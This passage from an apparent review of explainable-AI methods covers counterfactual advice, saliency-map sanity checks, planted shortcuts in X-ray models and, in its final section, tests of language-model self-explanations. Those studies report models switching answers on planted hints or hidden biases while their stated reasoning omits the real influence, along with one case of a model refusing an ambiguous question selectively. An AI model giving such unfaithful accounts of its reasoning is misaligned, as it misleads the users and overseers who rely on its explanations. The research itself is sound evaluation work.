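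They propose running the model on the change in question. One run is enough to test one planned change, but broader questions take more. They estimate that it would take roughly 20,000 runs to find out whether a model responds to any of ten pixels in a watermark, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. That estimate assumes a limit on how fast the model's output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

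### Similar applicants, different advice

Counterfactuals avoid this problem because they come from running the model, but they can lead to opposite advice for two nearly identical people. Suppose a lender approves small loans of up to £10,000 and secured loans of £20,000 or more, but refuses anything in between. Someone who asks for £14,900 would be advised to ask for less, and someone who asks for £15,100 would be advised to ask for more, because £10,000 is the nearest approved amount for the first and £20,000 for the second.

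Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some continuous models, no method that gives each person a single explanation can be both recourse sensitive and robust. A method is recourse sensitive if its explanation points in a direction that leads to a good enough outcome whenever one is within the person's reach. It is robust if a small change in the person's features never makes the explanation jump.

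In the loan example, suppose people can change their request by at most £6,000. Below £14,000, only a smaller request can succeed, so the recommended change must be negative. Above £16,000, only a larger request can succeed, so it must be positive. If the recommendation changes smoothly with the amount requested, it must be zero somewhere between £14,000 and £16,000. A person requesting that amount would be told to change nothing, even though either a smaller or a larger request could succeed.

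In another of their examples, a website accepts a profile photograph only if the person's brightness differs enough from the background's. One rejected photograph would have been accepted with a darker background, but SHAP, LIME and the gradient methods all produced flat heat maps that didn't show how to change it.

The theorem proves only that some models are troublesome. If every blend of two approved applicants would also be approved, the nearest counterfactual is both recourse sensitive and robust. Linear models meet this condition. The lender in the running example doesn't. For applicants with a late payment, it approves an income of 28 with savings of 5 and an income of 52 with savings of 1, but refuses the midpoint, an income of 40 with savings of 3.

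Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should come first when the two goals conflict. That seems right, since smooth advice doesn't help people if it doesn't work. They also suggest giving people several options at once, as DiCE does. Applicants on either side of £15,000 could then both hear about the small loan and the secured one.

### Grounds for overturning a decision

Some applicants think the lender was wrong to refuse them, so they don't want to meet its terms. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) show that the usual explanations give these applicants little they can use to challenge the refusal, even when their instincts about the case are correct.

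If a counterfactual shows that the lender would approve someone almost identical to a rejected applicant, and the two deserve the same decision, then the model is wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be the approval. A LIME explanation in which asking for a larger loan improves the applicant's chances is even weaker evidence of a wrong decision. If LIME's linear approximation fits the model closely enough, the model's estimate must be inaccurate for some similar applicant. But most models are inaccurate for some applicants, and an inaccurate estimate doesn't necessarily put anyone on the wrong side of the approval threshold.

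Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal by the lender's own standards. One is a wrong entry in the applicant's record, such as a late payment that never happened. If the corrected score reaches the threshold, a lender that trusts its model has to approve the loan. Another is evidence the model never considered. If software flags a student for cheating, for example, the student can produce dated drafts and handwritten notes.

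The remaining kind is disagreement among equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers a program starts from, and different choices give models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose 70 out of 100 such models refuse an applicant and 30 approve. Either the 70 or the 30 are wrong, depending on which decision the applicant's true chance of repaying warrants, so a model picked at random has at least about a 30% chance of being wrong about this person. The argument assumes that the applicant's data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it picked. A lender could still reply that most of the models refuse the applicant, so a split like this seems a better reason to review the decision than to reverse it automatically.

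### Stating how far an explanation holds

Explanation cards, introduced in the previous section, can supply the missing knowledge about the model. For the card about German credit records, Günther and colleagues found when the advice holds by following the decision tree's questions down to the group that contains the counterfactual. Each question sets a limit on one feature. Together the limits form a box, and the model approves everyone inside it.

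The box explains the card's warning about checking accounts and supports its guarantee that housing and other loans make no difference. The card also states that similar applicants who are younger than 26.5, have no checking account and have less than 100 Deutschmarks saved would get the same refusal and advice.

A counterfactual that comes with such a box is informative even if the model could be any continuous function. A guarantee that larger savings will also work if everything else stays the same isn't enough by itself, because hardly anyone will match the applicant exactly on everything else.

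Günther and colleagues also designed a card for SHAP, using a model of heart disease. Raising one patient's age alone lowered the predicted risk, even though the SHAP values for age seemed to rise with age among similar patients, which suggests the opposite. The risk fell because age also affected the SHAP values of other features. The card shows how far predictions move when a program varies age for each of 50 similar patients. If the spread is wide, the doctor should not read the SHAP values as the effect of age.

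A card can show when the box is too small to aim for, though it can't fix every explanation. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether applicants and doctors understand the cards.

### Guaranteeing which features are enough

Logic-based methods build the guarantee into the explanation itself. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define a sufficient reason as a set of features that settles the output whatever values the other features take. With x for the applicant, S for the set and z for any other possible applicant, the condition is

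f(x_S ; z_rest) = f(x) for every z

where the left side is the output for someone with x's values on the features in S and z's values on the rest. A contrastive reason is a set of features for which some change flips the output while the rest stay fixed, much like a counterfactual.

The reference applicant in the running example has an income of 50, savings of 10 and no late payment. The income and the lack of a late payment are together a sufficient reason for approval, because the score is 250 even with no savings. Income alone isn't sufficient, because someone with the same income, no savings and a late payment scores 130.

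The refused applicant gets a less helpful answer. Changing any one of the three features can flip the decision, so the only sufficient reason for the refusal is all three together. A common complaint about such explanations is that a guarantee covering every possible case may need nearly every feature. Researchers have therefore relaxed the definition so that the output only has to stay the same with, say, 95% probability. This again allows the exceptions that make anchors uninformative for complicated models.

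Guarantees are also hard to compute, according to results summarised by Bassan and colleagues. For a decision tree, a program can quickly find a sufficient reason from which no feature can be removed, but finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard, meaning every known method can take explosively longer as the problem grows. For neural networks, finding the smallest one is harder still. The smallest contrastive reason is quick to find for a tree but NP-hard for a network. Under the relaxed, 95% version, even a sufficient reason from which no feature can be removed becomes NP-hard to find for a tree. Bassan and colleagues did find fast methods for reasons that hold on average over a whole dataset, but those don't explain why one person was refused.

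In practice, the computation needed depends on the model and the shortcuts used. One search method in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) took hours to explain outputs of networks whose neurons send all-or-nothing signals, so the researchers also tried a different logical encoding. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes how to merge neurons that behave alike and search the smaller network, with a guarantee that still holds for the original. *FAME* (2026) reports the first explanations of a related kind for a ResNet, a common type of image-recognition network, on a standard collection of small photographs. Exact methods can't handle a network of that size, which is tiny compared with a current language model.

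### Using an interpretable model instead

Günther and colleagues set out to formalise the conjecture that a model allows useful explanations of all its outputs only if it is simple. If explanations are reliable only for simple models, a lender might as well use a simple model and skip the explanations. This is close to Rudin's position, and their results give it some support.

But a model can be "simple" in the sense these theorems use and still be too big for a person to read. A tree with 20 questions in a row can have more than a million end points, too many for anyone to follow, yet SHAP values are informative about it in the formal sense once the applicant knows the limit on its depth. So the proofs aren't a reason to replace models that are too big to read but regular enough to explain. Even with a readable type of model, some questions take a lot of computation to answer, such as finding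 the smallest sufficient reason in a tree.

Rudin's case also rests on the existence of many equally accurate models. If the data allow a large and varied set of them, at least one is likely to be simple enough to read. Freiesleben and colleagues note that when models are equally accurate, designers can choose between them on other grounds, including interpretability. For example, Ustun and colleagues trained nine credit-card models that were about equally accurate but differed in how many features they used. Still, even a large set of accurate models could consist entirely of complicated ones, and the only way to find out is to compare models on the data in question.

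Rudin's best-known comparison involves COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula that some US courts use to predict reoffending. On records from Florida, a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did. This is good evidence against paying for COMPAS but weaker evidence about modern machine learning, because outsiders don't know how complex COMPAS is, and a stronger black-box model might have predicted better than both.

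Bilodeau and colleagues found that gradients sometimes predicted their networks' behaviour well on tabular data, and they suspect that the networks had learned something quite simple there. This is only indirect evidence about tabular data in general, but if they are right, a simple model built from the start should lose little accuracy on such data. A lender can check this by training a short points scheme or a shallow tree alongside its black box and comparing their errors on past applicants that neither model was trained on. If the difference is negligible, the lender seems to have little reason to use the black box. If it is large, no theorem can settle the choice, and the lender has to weigh extra wrongful refusals and defaults against the benefits of a readable model.

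An interpretable model chosen this way doesn't remove the arbitrariness either. An applicant near the threshold may still be rejected under the interpretable model and accepted under another equally accurate one. But they can see which rule counted against them, which makes it easier to spot a wrong entry or argue that the rule is unfair.

Rudin's proposal is hardest to apply to images and text. A single pixel, unlike income, means nothing by itself, so a points scheme over thousands of pixels would be simple in form but unreadable. Fokkema and colleagues suggest explaining a model through more abstract features, such as the brightness of the background in a profile photograph. This works when somebody can say what those features are, but when a network has to learn them from data, the step from pixels to features becomes another black box.

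*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents networks that learn groups of features and attribute the output to whole groups. It includes a proof that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions when the features in one group are correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are. It also gives a positive result for attributions to groups. A radiologist could see which patches of an X-ray the network had used, but not how it turned each patch into a number.

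## Tests of explanations where the right answer is known

The theorems in the previous section prove that an explanation can be wrong about some possible model, but not how often explanations are wrong about the models people actually train. Measuring that requires knowing the right answer. For the points scheme, the right answer can be read from the rules. They never use postcodes, so an explanation that attributed a refusal to the applicant's postcode would be false. Nobody can read the right answer from a network with millions of weights, so researchers set up cases in which they know at least part of it. They might erase what a model has learned, or plant a clue that it is bound to pick up, and then check whether the explanation reflects this.

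Most of these tests use images, where a person can see at a glance what an explanation points to.

### Heat maps and scrambled weights

A heat map (or saliency map) is an attribution laid over an image, colouring each part by how much it counted towards the output. The simplest kind colours each pixel by its gradient, meaning how much the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Gradient maps tend to be noisy. Guided Backprop makes a cleaner picture by discarding negative values as it works backwards through the network.

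Grad-CAM, a standard choice for chest X-rays, uses a coarser grid. The last layers of a typical network represent the image as a grid of perhaps ten squares by ten, with about a thousand numbers per square that record which patterns the network has detected there. Grad-CAM weights each pattern by its effect on the score, adds up the weighted values in each square, and enlarges the grid to the size of the original image.

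A heat map that highlights the bird in a photograph can look right even if it doesn't depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing the weights of a network that recognises everyday objects with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until it could no longer recognise anything. A map that described what the network had learned should have changed drastically. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps did, but maps from Guided Backprop, and from Guided Backprop combined with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same throughout.

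A companion test used networks trained to memorise wrong answers, created by shuffling the labels of the training images. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, but Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence, much as it did for a properly trained network.

The maps that failed resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines sharp transitions in a picture without using any model. Integrated Gradients did better, but the bird was still visible after randomisation. The method multiplies each pixel's slope by the pixel's difference from a blank image, so the bird's shape shows through even when the slopes are random. The attributions did change, but mostly in their signs, which many heat maps leave out, so a viewer could miss the change.

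Later work has made the verdict on Guided Backprop less clear. In a picture with a single object, a map that only traces edges can highlight the same area as a map that follows the network's reasoning. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a modified test using pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backprop marked the relevant object, and both it and the plain gradient passed the test. Results also depend on the similarity measure. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), after the last three layers of a network were randomized, one method's maps scored at least 0.99 for similarity on two measures, which is a clear failure, but only about 0.5 on a third.

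Passing these checks is weak evidence that an explanation is correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls them necessary but not sufficient, since a map can depend on the model's weights and still highlight the wrong parts of the input.

### Planted shortcuts

To test whether a map marks what a model relies on, researchers can plant a shortcut and confirm that the model uses it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after pasting a hospital's tag onto the images of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as faulty if adding the tag to other X-rays switched its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time. They also tried a striped pattern and a blurred background,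 and repeated the tests on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

For a faulty network and a tagged X-ray, the correct heat map marks only the tag. Adebayo and colleagues scored how closely the methods' maps matched this one, from almost 0 for unrelated pictures to 1 for identical ones. On the hand X-rays, four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. A tester who already suspects the tag can therefore use a heat map to confirm it, but none of the methods did this reliably for the blurred background.

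The maps also gave false positives. The sound network did not use the tag, but its maps for tagged X-rays still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same tag-only picture. With the dog photographs, gradient maps matched that picture slightly better for the sound network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that the network relied on it.

Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that heat maps of those X-rays would not reveal the fault. Their results are a little more mixed. For three of the four methods, the sound and faulty networks' maps of untagged hand X-rays did differ, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. But a hospital usually has no sound copy of its network for comparison, and no heat map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*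 (2022) proposes another way of scoring methods when the shortcut is unknown, and offers more hope that some of them could work.

False alarms were the larger problem in an experiment by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was no help. The third had no watermark. The network trained on the first version learned to rely on the watermark. Its chance of ranking a random dog above a random cat fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark was no longer informative.

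In their heat maps, five popular attribution methods, including versions of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, gave a watermarked area about twice the average importance, whether the watermark had been a useful or a worthless clue in the network's training. The presence of a watermark in the test picture accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, while the watermark's usefulness in training accounted for 2% or 3%. When Clark and colleagues stored the same pictures with high numbers for dark pixels instead of bright ones, the watermark mostly lowered the importance that three of the methods gave to the area it covered.

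Highlighting the watermark was sometimes correct. The network that had never seen a watermark did worse when one appeared mainly on dogs (85%, down from 90%), so the watermark was affecting its output and a faithful map should show it. The network trained with the worthless clue is a better test. It scored about 89% with or without watermarks, yet its maps marked them almost as strongly. Clark and colleagues discuss the possibility that even this network was detecting the watermark in order to ignore it. That would matter little to someone looking for shortcuts, because the map looks much the same whether or not the network relies on one. They did not test Grad-CAM, so the result may not extend to it.

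Other methods have had mixed results. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) tests a method that traces an output back to pixels in the training images. The researchers put a coloured patch on a growing share of the dog pictures used in training, then showed the network pictures of ships with the same patch. As the patch became more common in training, more of the pixels that the method scored highest fell inside it, as they should. But the researchers already knew which patch to put on the ships, so the test doesn't show whether the method would reveal a patch they didn't know about.

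*Hide and Seek* (2026) examines methods that score nameable concepts rather than pixels. As a network comes to depend on a planted shortcut, the scores for genuine concepts should shrink. In a test on photographs of celebrities, one method's scores for these concepts grew. Their correlation with the network's accuracy without the shortcut was −0.84, when it should have been strongly positive.

### Heat maps against radiologists' outlines

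On chest X-rays, researchers can use real disease instead of a planted clue, because radiologists can outline where it is. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven heat-map methods on ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists drew the outlines used as the answer key, and a separate group drew their own to show how closely people agree. One score measured the overlap between outlines. The other, the hit rate, was how often the hottest point of the map, or the single point a radiologist picked, fell inside the answer-key outline.

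Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its hit rate was on average 29% lower than the radiologists' and its overlap 27% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, which are often small. Grad-CAM's hit rate on them was 66% lower. Low resolution may be part of the reason, since Grad-CAM's map was a 14-by-14 grid stretched over an image about 2,000 pixels wide. Grad-CAM's overlap was better than the radiologists' on two findings, both of which cloud areas of lung.

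*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) repeated the test with newly trained networks and found much the same gap. The saliency map's hottest point fell inside the outline for 57.5% of 520 findings with a convolutional network (the older standard design for images) and 38.1% with a transformer (a newer design). Radiologists scored 88.8%.

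These scores are easy to misread as a measure of faithfulness. The radiologists' outline shows where the disease is, but the model may have used something else. If a network detects collapsed lungs from the letters in the corner of the film, a heat map that marks the corner doesn't overlap the lung but correctly shows what the network used. Saporta and colleagues point out that a poor score can come from a bad map, a bad model or both, and that their benchmark can't distinguish these cases. For example, their network was excellent at detecting tubes, pacemakers and other devices, but the hottest point of the map landed on the device only 36% of the time. The network could have been recognising patients who tend to have devices, or Grad-CAM could have put the heat in the wrong place.

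When a heat map misses the tumour in a brain scan, it may be correctly showing that the model relied on something else. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) used a public collection of brain scans. Earlier research reported that the type of tumour in these scans can be predicted without looking at the tumour, partly from which slice of the brain the scan shows. The 2026 study's network identified about 95% of pituitary tumours correctly, but the hottest point of the heat map fell inside the tumour on only 7% of those scans. This low figure shouldn't count against the heat map unless we know what the network used.

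A good score can be just as misleading. The heart is always in roughly the same place, so a box that never moves can correctly mark an enlarged heart. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, drew a box around the highlighted area of each map and compared it with boxes of the same size placed elsewhere, including at the centre of the image. For enlarged hearts, a fixed box met one of the looser standards every time. On the X-rays from Saporta and colleagues' benchmark, Grad-CAM and a closely related method beat the repositioned boxes on only two of eight findings. Radiologists beat those boxes on four to seven, so the comparison isn't impossibly strict.

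Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, found a way to make the outline also show which part of the image the model relied on. They used an image editor to remove the disease from the outlined area and kept only the cases in which the model's answer flipped. They also edited the rest of the image and dropped any case in which that changed the answer. The remaining answers demonstrably depended on the outlined area, so a map that missed it was wrong about what the model relied on.

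They applied this filter to models that answer written questions about images, and none of eleven existing methods reliably found the right area. On one of the three datasets, the best method reached an overlap of 39%, but it did so by marking almost the whole image. The filter's drawback is that it discards every case in which the model relied on a shortcut outside the outline, and a hospital would most want a heat map to expose those cases.

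### Removing what the explanation marks

Deletion and insertion tests don't require an outline. If the parts of the input that an explanation highlights did matter, hiding them should change the model's score quickly (deletion), and adding them to a blank input should restore it quickly (insertion).

It is difficult to choose what should replace the removed pixels. A grey square on an X-ray is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the score may fall because of the square itself. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes how researchers tried to avoid this problem by removing the marked pixels from all the images and retraining the network. In that test, several attribution methods did about as well as picking pixels at random. Later researchers objected that filling every gap with one fixed value distorts this test too.

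Deletion and insertion can favour different explanations, even for the simple three-feature lending model described earlier. The refused applicant scores 50 and the reference applicant scores 350. Suppose one explanation ranks savings first, then income, then the late payment, as SHAP does, and another swaps the first two.

| Step | Savings first | Income first |
|---|---|---|
| **Deletion: start with the applicant, put in the reference values** | 50 | 50 |
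| After one feature | 210 | 150 |
| After two features | 310 | 310 |
| **Insertion: start with the reference, put in the applicant's values** | 350 | 350 |
| After one feature | 270 | 250 |
| After two features | 170 | 170 |

Deletion and insertion favour different rankings, though neither ranking is wrong about the model. Deletion favours the ranking that puts savings first, because replacing the applicant's savings also shrinks the penalty for the late payment. Insertion favours the one that puts income first, because the reference applicant has no late payment, so low savings carry a smaller penalty.

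Akter and colleagues found this kind of conflict in their work on brain scans. They trained a second network to keep its heat maps consistent when a scan is flipped or cropped. The share of scans with the heat map's hottest point inside the tumour rose from 27% to 36%. The insertion score improved, the deletion score got worse, and a third score based on removing whole regions did not change. Someone who reported only the insertion score could have claimed that the explanations had become more faithful.

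Some heat maps do pass such tests. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, found that Grad-CAM maps of two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers matched radiologists' outlines much better than shuffled maps did. The maps of one classifier also passed an insertion test, scoring 0.690 against 0.666 for adding pixels at random. That difference is too large to be chance, but small for something a doctor is supposed to rely on.

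### When methods disagree

A user without an answer key can still compare several methods on the same case. Chapagai and colleagues did this by measuring how strongly each heat map concentrated on the chest rather than the edges of the film. With their convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP largely agreed about which maps were well concentrated (correlations of 0.66 to 0.79), but LIME agreed much less with either (0.06 to 0.45). With the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately, and Grad-CAM agreed little with either (0.08 to 0.22). So a hospital can't use results from one network to decide which method to distrust on another.

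Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they answer different questions about the model. Agreement between them is also weak evidence that they are right, since in Clark and colleagues' experiment all five methods marked the watermark whether or not it was a useful clue. When methods disagree, someone can pick the most convenient result. A provider can also deliberately make a model's explanations look harmless.

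### Advice that fails after retraining

Running the altered application shows whether counterfactual advice works on the lender's current model, but the lender may have trained a new model on more recent cases by the time the applicant has made the changes. The proper test is to generate the advice from the old model and run the altered application through the new one.

The refused applicant in the running example could qualify by raising savings from 2 to 5. Suppose the lender then retrains the model, and the only change is that the larger penalty for a late payment now applies when savings are below 6. An applicant who followed the advice exactly would score 150 + 50 − 120 = 80, and the lender would refuse them again. With savings of 6, they would score 150 + 60 − 40 = 170. The buffer that Ustun and colleagues suggested therefore protects against some changes in the model as well as changes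 in the applicant's life.

Retraining a lender's model can make its advice to an applicant wrong even when the economy and the borrowers stay the same, because the new model may be equally accurate but produce a different result for the same applicant. The lender can measure this problem before sending any advice by training several versions of its model on different samples of past applicants and counting how often advice based on one version also works under the others.

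### A faithful explanation can still be useless

All these tests examine how an explanation relates to a model, which is separate from whether the explanation helps anyone. Two of the studies above also include evidence on whether explanations help.

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For the faulty classifier, the median answer was 4 without explanations and 3 with heat maps. People who saw heat maps gave the sound classifier a median of 4, so the maps made them somewhat warier of the faulty one, but not enough to reject it. Warning people that the classifier might rely on a shortcut didn't lower the heat-map group's median for the faulty classifier. The median fell to 2 only among people who received both the warning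 and a method that scored named concepts, including the shortcut.

The chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a misplaced heat map is a sign that a finding is wrong, a check doctors might naturally make. Between 47% and 66% of the findings their networks reported were false alarms. Their Grad-CAM maps had easily passed the randomisation test, yet the maps for false alarms were usually about as well placed as those for correct findings. The maps may still have been faithful, because if a network misclassifies a harmless shadow in the chest as a tumour, a faithful map will highlight that shadow.

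The network's confidence was a better guide to false alarms than the placement of its heat maps. On X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, 57% of the convolutional network's reported findings were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the best-placed heat maps reduced that to 50%, while keeping the half with the highest confidence reduced it to 42%. At the hospital that supplied the training data, selecting by heat map left a slightly higher share of false alarms than keeping every finding.

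## Tests of explanations given by and for language models

A heat map or a SHAP value comes from a separate program that probes a finished model. A large language model, a network trained on huge amounts of text to continue the text it receives, can also write out reasons itself. A user can give it a loan application or a patient's notes, ask for a decision, and then ask why. Researchers call the reply a self-explanation. Many recent models also write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the answer.

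A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates an answer, one likely word after another. The stated reason may therefore not be the one that determined the answer, even if it reads like a description of the model's calculation. A chain of thought is somewhat more likely to be accurate than an explanation written afterwards, because the model uses it as input when producing the answer. But the model can still use facts that the chain of thought leaves out.

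Free text also has no fixed list of features. The lender in the running example uses three features, so a program can try every combination. With a page of clinical notes, testers have to decide what counts as one fact and rewrite the page without it, and they may accidentally change something else. The same model may also give different answers to the same question, so a single changed answer may be due to chance.

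*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary clinic deciding which chest-pain patients need to see a cardiologist the same day. A blood test for heart damage changes from "pending" to "elevated". With a linear model, the staff can see exactly how the new result affects the decision. A chat assistant produces a new, sensible rationale, but nothing connects the change in its reasons to the change in the test result.

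### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation includes what influenced its answer by planting a clue that changes the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues used clues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The clues shifted the models' answers, but the explanations didn't mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

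Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and again with hints towards a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it or that a leaked answer key listed it. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. Another language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases, ranging from 40% to 90% across the 12 models. The rate varied little with model size but differed by kind of hint. The models acknowledged the leaked answer key 79% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had picked the same option in an earlier conversation only 36% of the time.

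These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. A second judging procedure, which began with a keyword search, gave 83% overall, and for one model it gave 99% instead of 68%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. A bank therefore can't assume that a published rate holds for its own model and documents.

A bank or other organisation that stores only the final answer loses most mentions of the hint. By a rough keyword count, about 87% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 29% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found that in 55% of cases the reasoning acknowledged the hint but the final answer did not.

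The results were worse on medical questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 86% to 92% right without hints. When a line in the prompt stated that a wrong option was correct, they chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never acknowledged the hint, and Claude did in about half of the cases, though the program that looked for acknowledgements may have missed subtle ones. A referral letter that names the wrong diagnosis might have a similar effect, although real notes rarely contain such a blunt instruction. The doctor would then read a plausible argument for the wrong disease and not be told that the letter had prompted it.

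Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that hint tests exploit a weakness that disappears as models improve. The three models in the medical test clearly still had this weakness. But the objection does reveal a gap in hint tests, because a model that ignores every planted hint may still conceal other influences on its answers.

### Influences that nobody planted

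Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) search for such influences automatically in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. One language model reads a few applications and proposes facts that might matter, such as the applicant's religion or the formality of the writing. It then writes two versions of each application that differ in that fact, and the model under test decides both. The fact counts as an unstated bias if one version does significantly better and the tested model's reasoning cites the fact in no more than 30% of the pairs that received opposite decisions.

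The loan test used seven models and up to 2,500 synthetic applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair of applications with identical finances, its reasoning treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12% of the pairs where the decision flipped. Two of Google's Gemma models favoured formally written applications by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Similar tests on hiring and university admissions also found unstated biases. Across all three tasks, the gender biases favoured women and the ethnicity biases favoured minorities.

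Nobody could spot a shift of three or four points by reading explanations one at a time. A bank with a few thousand old applications could find it with this method before relying on a model, but would still have to decide whether the influence is legitimate. Finding no influence would be less informative than finding one, because the search covers only facts that the helper model proposes. When the researchers instructed a model to apply secret biases, the search caught 85% of them. The rewriting can also introduce other differences. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed facts for that reason, and some faulty pairs may have got through.

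### Comparing stated effects with real ones

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares how strongly each fact affects a model's answer with how often the model's explanations cite that fact. In the opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74 of 100 trials, and its explanations cited age, skills and character. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, yet the explanations never mentioned gender.

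For a concept C in a question x, the two quantities are roughly

real effect = average over changed versions x′ of D( P(answer | x′) ‖ P(answer | x) )

stated effect = share of explanations that cite C as a reason

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. In the nursing example, the swap moves the probabilities for the two candidates from 26% and 74% to 70% and 30%, so gender has a real effect of about 0.42 and a stated effect of zero. The faithfulness score is the correlation between real and stated effects across the concepts in a question. A score of 1 means perfect correlation, and a negative score means the explanations tend to cite the concepts that matter least.

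Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions designed to elicit social bias and 30 from medical exams, with 50 responses to each version of a question. The brackets give 90% ranges.

| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

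The ranges are too wide to rank the models, all of which are now old. The individual cases are more useful. In one medical question, a 19-year-old cheerleader had collapsed, insisted that she was fat and refused hospital meals. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, which had smaller effects (0.07 and 0.10).

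A model with a high score can also make the more harmful kind of omission. GPT-3.5 scored best on the social-bias questions, yet its explanations concealed social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o more often concealed an effect that probably comes from safety training. When asked whether a rich man or a low-income man was incompetent, it answered that the question was too ambiguous to decide. When the incomes were removed, it frequently picked one of the men, even though the question was just as ambiguous.

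The method needs a second language model to rewrite the questions, and that model sometimes makes mistakes. The method can also fail when facts are correlated, because the model being tested may infer the missing fact from one that remains.

Later medical studies adapt the deletion test for heat maps by removing facts that a model cites and checking whether its answer changes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested six models on 150 exam questions and found that only 23% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed. Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the material behind one reasoning step at a time, which changed the answer for about 10% of the steps. Both teams conclude that the stated reasons often have little to do with the answer.

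This is weaker evidence than it looks. In the running example, the reference applicant would still be well above the threshold with the refused applicant's value on any one feature. All three features count towards the approval, but the deletion test would classify each of them as irrelevant. Similarly, if a patient has five signs of the same disease, removing one might not change the diagnosis. Bolla and colleagues also found that deletions changed correct answers less often (21%) than wrong ones (40%). They take this as a sign of shortcuts, but clear cases with plenty of spare evidence would produce the same pattern.

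Their worked example, a newborn with a cleft palate and a malformed vessel at the heart, raises another doubt. Two of the three concepts that passed the test are diagnoses rather than findings in their summary of the case, so it is hard to tell what the program removed.

A doctor can make better use of the idea with a single patient. If the model's explanation cites a raised blood marker, the doctor can run the notes again with a normal value, repeating the run a few times to rule out chance. If the answer doesn't change, the model would make the same recommendation without the raised marker, though the marker may still have influenced the original answer.

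### Predicting the next answer

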